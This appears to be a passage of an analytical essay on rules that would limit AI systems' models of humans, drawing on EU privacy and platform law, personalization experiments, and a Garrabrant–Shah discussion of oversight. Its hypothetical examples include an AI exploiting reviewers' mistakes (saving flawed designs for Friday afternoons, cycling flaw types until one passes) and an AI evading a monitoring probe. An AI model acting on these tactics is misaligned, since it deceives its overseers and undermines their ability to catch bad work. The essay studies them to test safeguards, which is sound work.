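Behavior alone can reveal even a person's weaknesses. A log might show that one reviewer usually catches 90 percent of flawed designs but only 30 percent on Friday afternoons. An AI that saves its worst designs for Friday afternoons is exploiting that reviewer, even though it has no information about whether the reviewer is tired, in a hurry or thinking about the weekend.

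## Where a rule could separate permitted models from forbidden ones

To stop an AI from saving its worst designs for Friday afternoons, designers could withhold the log of the reviewer's past decisions, limit what training can teach the AI about any one reviewer, allow it to forecast only large groups, restrict what it computes internally, or forbid it to exploit its predictions. Each rule would draw the line between permitted and forbidden models in a different place, and the table gives a simple version of each.

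| Where the rule applies | Rule | A system it permits | A system it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | No personal history | A list of the most popular films | A feed based on what one user has watched |
| **Training** | No one person's data may noticeably change the model | A click model fitted to noisy counts | A recommender that stores a vector for each user |
| **Outputs** | Forecasts only about large groups | A forecast of a city's electricity use | A click probability for one visitor |
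| **Internals** | No parts that stand for beliefs or reasoning | A table of click rates | A language model that tracks what a character believes |
| **Use** | No manipulation of people | A digital twin that fills in surveys | A cancellation page designed to confuse customers |

### Inputs: no personal history

European law already has a definition that could support a rule about inputs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". UK law has the same wording, and the ICO's *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?*, a guide from the British data regulator, quotes it in full. The definition's examples include predicting someone's health, preferences, interests, behavior or movements. It doesn't depend on the method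 used, so a site that raises its forecast for an identifiable visitor after four clicks out of five is profiling that visitor, even if the user state is a single number.

The GDPR restricts profiling without banning it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, also requires the largest services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is "not based on profiling" (Article 38, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that this applies to personalized ads too, because recommender systems also select ads. Companies can still make the personalized version the default. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, has complained that YouTube makes the other version hard to find. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked a court to free it from this and other duties. It lost and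 has appealed, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

Both provisions were still in force in late 2026. A year earlier, the European Commission had proposed changes to the GDPR, including a narrower definition of personal data that would also have narrowed the meaning of profiling. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a draft by the member states that dropped both this change and a proposed change to the article on automated decisions. In October the member states agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The European Parliament had not settled its position, and its talks had paused by early December, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish business association Svenskt Näringsliv.

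Inspectors can check an input rule from outside by creating test accounts with different histories. If a feed ignores history, an account that has watched football and one that has watched cooking should receive similar videos. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 68 accounts operated by language models to study how TikTok's feed responds to a user's behavior. Such tests can also reveal gaps in a rule. The DSA bans platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, and *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) found no sign that TikTok's formal ads broke this rule. But influencer posts and other commercial content, which the DSA doesn't define as advertising, closely matched the interests TikTok had inferred for its young users.

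Removing personal data from product recommendations can reduce sales. In an experiment with about half a million customers of Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company, researchers stopped using personal data to choose the home-page recommendations for half of them. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* reports that these customers clicked on recommended products 75 percent less often than the others. Harvard Business Review's *What If All Personal-Data Use Were Banned?* (2024) reports that purchases fell 81 percent and that mainstream products and large sellers received more exposure.

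In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimate much smaller losses at Netflix. They fitted a model to the choices of two million viewers and used it to simulate other recommenders. Engagement would fall by 16 percent with random recommendations, 12 percent with recommendations based on popularity, and 4 percent with matrix factorization. By these estimates, popularity alone provides only a quarter of the current system's gain over random recommendations. The estimates come from simulations rather than from switching personalization off, although the model's predictions of how viewers switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with the results of a randomized test.

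The Netflix estimate includes titles that viewers find by searching, whereas the 75 percent at Alibaba covers only clicks on recommended products. Shoppers who ignored a poor recommendation may have searched for what they wanted. The size of the loss therefore depends on what other ways people have to find things, as well as on how much can be learned from their histories.

Personalization also has drawbacks for users. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a Spotify experiment in which more personalized recommendations raised engagement but narrowed the range of content each user consumed. Users also became less alike.

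These losses support Christiano's prediction that companies would resist a restriction on human models, at least where their business depends on personal taste. An AI that designs alloys would lose almost nothing if it had no access to people's viewing histories.

An input rule can fail when people reveal their tastes during a visit. In Keinan and Ben-Porat's example, the recommender has no stored history, but has population data in which half of all visitors like items in category A with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.10. If an anonymous visitor likes one such item, the chance that the visitor belongs to the first group rises from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90 percent. After a second liked item, it is 99 percent. The recommender can personalize within two steps using only population data and the visitor's responses. A stricter rule could forbid it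 to use those responses, but that would also stop a shop from suggesting batteries to someone who has just put a flashlight in the basket.

### Training: differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can depend on any one person's data. Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists introduced it in 2006. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them also includes one person's data. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

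P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. Suppose that without Maya's data, the chance of getting a model that recommends horror films to teenagers is 20 percent. With her data, the chance must be between 18.1 and 22.1 percent. A larger ε gives weaker protection, and at ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000.

For a table of counts in which each person appears once, developers can achieve differential privacy by adding random noise to every count. At ε = 0.1, a standard method moves each count up or down by an average of 10. For a neural network, developers usually limit how much each person's data can affect a training step, then add noise to the step.

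A model trained this way can still make a good forecast about a person whose history it receives later. For example, the video site showed three documentaries to each of 10,000 visitors and counted how many people clicked on none, one, two or three. If noise changes the counts from 3,776, 3,552, 1,968 and 704 to 3,788, 3,543, 1,983 and 697, the two-type model fitted to the noisy counts puts 32 percent of visitors in a group that clicks with probability 0.59 and the rest in a group that clicks with probability 0.20. For a new visitor who clicks on four documentaries out of five, it forecasts a 0.57 probability of clicking on the next one, compared with 0.58 without the noise.

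Differential privacy guarantees only that a model would be much the same without any one person's data, so it doesn't prevent someone from using the model to draw conclusions about an individual. If a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can draw conclusions about a smoker who never took part in it.

The rule is more useful for keeping an AI from learning about a small group. If the twelve members of a review board supplied the training data, the noise in a count of their votes would be about as large as the count. Developers could use the rule to prevent an AI from learning during training how its overseers vote, but the AI could still learn this from a record of their votes in its input.

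ε describes the training procedure, so inspectors can't measure it by examining the finished model. They need the training code and evidence that the developers ran it. They can also toss a coin to decide whether to include an invented person's records in the training data, then see whether an expert with access to the model can tell if the records were included. At ε = 0.1, no method can be right more than 52.5 percent of the time on average, so a clearly higher success rate over many trials would show that the developers broke the rule. A low success rate is weaker evidence that they complied, because a better method might have succeeded.

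The training rule wrongly permits models that exploit weaknesses people share. In the key-pressing task, the adversary built by Dezfouli and colleagues increased people's errors using only patterns learned from the pooled data of hundreds of others. With enough participants, differentially private training would preserve those patterns.

### Outputs: only large groups

An output rule would let an AI forecast the combined behavior of a group of, say, 1,000 or more people, but would forbid any forecast about a smaller group. An inspector can easily check the size of the group in a single forecast, but several permitted forecasts can be combined to produce a forbidden one.

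Suppose a company has 1,001 employees, and an AI forecasts that 83.4 of them will click on a link in a fraudulent email. It also forecasts 82.6 clicks among the 1,000 employees other than the head of security. A rule that only permitted forecasts about large groups would allow both. But an expected total is the sum of the individual probabilities, so subtracting the second forecast from the first shows that the AI gives the head of security a 0.8 chance of clicking.

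Even if the AI refuses to forecast two groups that differ by one person, forecasts for other overlapping groups can reveal an individual's probability of clicking. Suppose the minimum group size is two, and the expected clicks are 0.9 for Ana and Ben, 1.1 for Ana and Maya, and 0.6 for Ben and Maya. Ana's probability is then (0.9 + 1.1 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. Similar algebra works for larger groups.

Adding noise to each forecast helps, but someone who can request many forecasts can average much of it away. Differential privacy measures this loss of protection by adding up the values of ε for separate forecasts. Twenty forecasts at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 2, which allows one person's data to change the probability of any given set of results by a factor of up to about 7.4. A simpler solution is to divide people into fixed groups that don't overlap and forecast only for those groups, but this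 means refusing most of the questions a planner might ask.

The EU's AI Act restricts AI predictions about who will commit crimes more tightly than predictions about where crimes will happen. Article 5(1)(d) forbids using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit an offense if the assessment is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. The law firm Wiggin gives the example of police who predict crime from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban uses the GDPR's definition of profiling and doesn't cover all crime forecasting. According to a summary of the Commission's guidelines by the law firm Freshfields, police may still predict where crime is likely, unless they use location data to profile a person. They may also use AI to support a human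 assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

The AI Act therefore combines a rule about outputs with a rule about inputs. Its exception for location data matters because a forecast about a group can easily become a forecast about a member. Suppose a system predicts 30 thefts next year in a housing complex with 1,000 residents. If police then raise every resident's risk score, they are treating a forecast about a place as information about each person, though the forecast doesn't even show that the thieves live in the complex.

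A rule that set only a minimum group size would not cover this step or the video site's forecast of 0.58 for everyone with four clicks out of five. The site can publish that figure as a fact about a large group, then use it to decide what to show one member of the group.

### Internals: a permitted class or a probe

Arbital's behaviorist genie follows a rule about what the AI computes. People could enforce such a rule by listing the permitted types of model, such as tables of rates and networks with at most four units. If people build every model, an inspector only has to read the designs. The rule is much harder to enforce if the AI can build new models inside a large network.

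Arbital suggests that if an AI is made of known algorithms, people could approve each new subject before the AI works on it. Leaving "how to manipulate the programmers" off the list of approved subjects might then be most of what is needed, provided the AI never bypasses the list, even by accident.

The other way is to search the AI's internal numbers for mental content with probes, which have already found representations of users' ages and of characters' beliefs in language models. Arbital imagines one new modeling problem per second, or 86,400 a day, and at that pace even an accurate probe would make many mistakes. Suppose 1 percent of these problems involve a mental model of a person. A probe that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would miss about 43 cases a day and raise about 4,300 false alarms. If developers also penalize the AI whenever the probe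 flags something, training may favor mental models that the probe can't detect, just as selecting designs for approval favors flaws that reviewers miss.

Any rule that forbids models of mental content would permit a table of one reviewer's error rates by day and hour, even though an AI would need only that table to exploit the reviewer's mistakes on Friday afternoons. Such a rule might forbid the tram model because it represents what commuters expect, even though it describes no particular commuter and is useful mainly for planning.

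### Use: no manipulation, whatever the model

A rule about how predictions are used can apply to any model. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the practices banned by the AI Act include manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behavior and systems that exploit vulnerabilities related to age or disability. A ban on all influence would be too broad, because even a weather forecast changes what people do.

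The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, including serious harm to users' mental well-being. In July 2026, the Commission found that Instagram and Facebook violated the law through addictive features, as MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports. These features included personalized recommendations, but also infinite scrolling, which requires no prediction. In November, the EU told TikTok to change its feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

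Test accounts can show what a feed offers, but they have no opinions or habits to change. Measuring the feed's influence takes a randomized experiment with real people. Even then, the size of the effect doesn't show whether the system manipulated people or gave them good reasons, so someone also has to judge its methods.

The Commission can fine a large platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA. This gives companies a reason to comply, but it wouldn't deter an AI that is trying to deceive its operators. A restriction on human models is meant to deny such an AI the means of deception, whereas a rule about use leaves it with those means and relies on somebody noticing the misuse. A ban on manipulation also permits a detailed simulation of a suffering person, as long as nobody uses the results to manipulate anyone. The ban might even let the transit designer submit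 only designs that will pass review, since that doesn't change what any reviewer believes or wants.

### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

To enforce a ban on manipulation, overseers must tell manipulation from legitimate work that involves people. Garrabrant doubts they can, and came to see this as the strongest reason for avoiding human models altogether. Garrabrant explained the argument in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, two years after *Thoughts on Human Models* appeared.

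In that conversation, Garrabrant said that human modeling and manipulation are close mainly in the sense that overseers can't easily distinguish them. Garrabrant thought that after perhaps twenty years of hard work, researchers might be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but saw no hope of telling whether it models people to manipulate them or for a legitimate purpose. On this view, it is safer to forbid all thinking about people, because overseers could more easily tell when a system breaks that rule.

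Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as the permitted work comes closer to manipulation, but was considerably more optimistic about it. Shah also thought it misleading to ask whether a system models humans, and suggested a scale from 0 to 10 instead. In Shah's view, a system's position depends mainly on its task. A system that does physics needs little information about people and one that does marketing needs a lot, even if developers train both with the same method.

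Garrabrant replied that the feedback in training matters too. If people judge only a system's results, such as whether it predicted a protein's shape correctly, their feedback can contain almost no information about people. If they also judge how the system reached its results, their feedback contains information about how they think. Shah accepted this point, having not appreciated it before the conversation. Shah guessed that feedback on the process might increase the information about humans in a physics system tenfold, a number Shah admitted was made up, but by only about 1 percent in a marketing system.

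Feedback on a system's process can help people notice that it reasons badly, but it also teaches the system about those people. A strict restriction on human models would therefore make this kind of oversight harder. Without such feedback, a system may have to search at length for ways to reason, and Garrabrant acknowledged that the result could be alien and hard to understand. Garrabrant wanted researchers to study approaches both with and without human models because their risks are so different. Shah thought an approach without human models was far less likely to succeed and wouldn't put resources into it, but favored directing AI toward physics and engineering instead of sales and marketing.

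Shah also doubted that the protection would last. A system that knows nothing about people can't easily plan to deceive them. But a system far more intelligent than humans might seek more resources, start to study the world, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such a system forever.

Garrabrant's claim seems right for systems with a narrow subject. Shah's example was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Overseers would have good reason to be alarmed if they found signs that it models human psychology. But a system that designs public transit needs some knowledge of people, so overseers would learn little from finding it.

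### Setting a limit

Even if human modeling is a matter of degree, developers can set a limit. EU law counts a platform as very large if 10 percent of the EU's population uses it each month, although a platform just above that limit differs little from one just below it. Amazon and Zalando have contested their designations in court, but the limit is workable because officials can estimate the number of users and a larger platform can do more harm. Differential privacy and minimum group sizes also use numerical limits. The main weakness of these limits is that a model can satisfy them and still be useful for manipulation.

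For human models, Garrabrant suggested checking for something like mutual information between the system and humans. Garrabrant didn't mean plain mutual information to be the actual test, and thought researchers may still have to invent the right concept. Plain mutual information would also count models that contain nothing about people. Suppose a ferry captain sails whenever the tide is high, which is half the time, and never otherwise. A model of the tide then provides one full bit of information about whether the captain will sail. Donald Hobson, a participant in the discussion, suggested counting only the information that remains once physics and other background facts are known. Given the tide, the model provides no further information about the captain.

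Audits could use a more specific measure, which is how much information a system has about reviewers' mistakes. Anyone who recognizes a good design can predict reviewers' verdicts fairly well, and this does no harm. The danger comes from a system that predicts verdicts better than the quality of the designs allows, because it then has information about the mistakes. In the transit example, where reviewers approve 90 percent of good designs and 10 percent of bad ones, a system with information only about each design's quality has zero bits of information about the mistakes, and one that can predict every verdict has 0.47 bits per design. Developers could estimate the figure by having the system predict verdicts on designs whose quality they know, provided the system predicts as well as it can.

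But even a very low limit in bits could allow serious harm. Suppose reviewers approve 10 percent of bad designs, but a system can pick out a tenth of those designs that reviewers approve 20 percent of the time. This requires less than 0.01 bits of information per design, yet by submitting only those designs, the system doubles its chance of getting a bad one approved. It would be better to limit the effect itself, which developers could measure by comparing how often reviewers approve bad designs the system selected with how often they approve bad designs chosen at random. Developers would need a way to find out afterwards which designs were bad.

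Shah's emphasis on the task suggests a cruder limit: letting an AI work on proteins and metals but not on advertising. Developers can easily check which tasks they assign, but they would still have to decide about mixed cases such as transit and watch for a physics system that starts to learn about people.

### Models trained on human text

All these rules are easier to apply to a system built for one purpose than to a general-purpose language model trained on human writing. A chatbot user's messages are a personal history. The DSA's duty to offer an option without profiling also covers very large search engines, and Peers notes that the Commission added ChatGPT to that list in August 2026. A chatbot could work without earlier conversations, but it must use the user's latest message to answer it.

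Differential privacy works best when each person's data are separate, but people write about each other. Suppose 1,000 authors have written about the same executive. If the rule limits each author's influence to ε = 0.1, their combined influence can reach a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which does not protect the executive. A model can learn how people in general think, and what deceives them, from millions of authors without depending much on any one of them.

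Output rules are hard to apply to a chatbot because it mostly produces text instead of forecasts. Someone might ask it for an email that would convince a cautious engineer who distrusts consultants. Only one person in the company may fit that description, but the reply contains no probability and names no group, so an inspector has nothing to compare with the minimum group size.

A strict ban on mental content would exclude these models, because they already represent some of what characters in a story believe. Garrabrant and Shah discussed training systems without human data instead, for instance by having them practice against themselves in a simulated environment. That works for Go, but Shah expected it to be very hard for general reasoning, which a system can learn much more easily from humans. If he was right, developers who adopted the ban would have to give up the most capable systems,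 the loss Christiano thought nobody would accept.

A ban on manipulation can cover a chatbot as easily as a click predictor, but the chatbot already has much of the knowledge about people that the original proposals would have withheld. Developers could still withhold information about particular people, such as the names, schedules and past decisions of the AI's supervisors. Developers control most of these records, and the AI rarely needs them for its work.

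This protection would weaken as the AI learned from its supervisors' responses. Each of the five reviewers described earlier always overlooks one of five kinds of flaw. An AI that has no information about which kind its reviewer overlooks could submit designs with each kind in turn. On average, it would get a flawed design approved on the third attempt, unless somebody noticed the pattern first.
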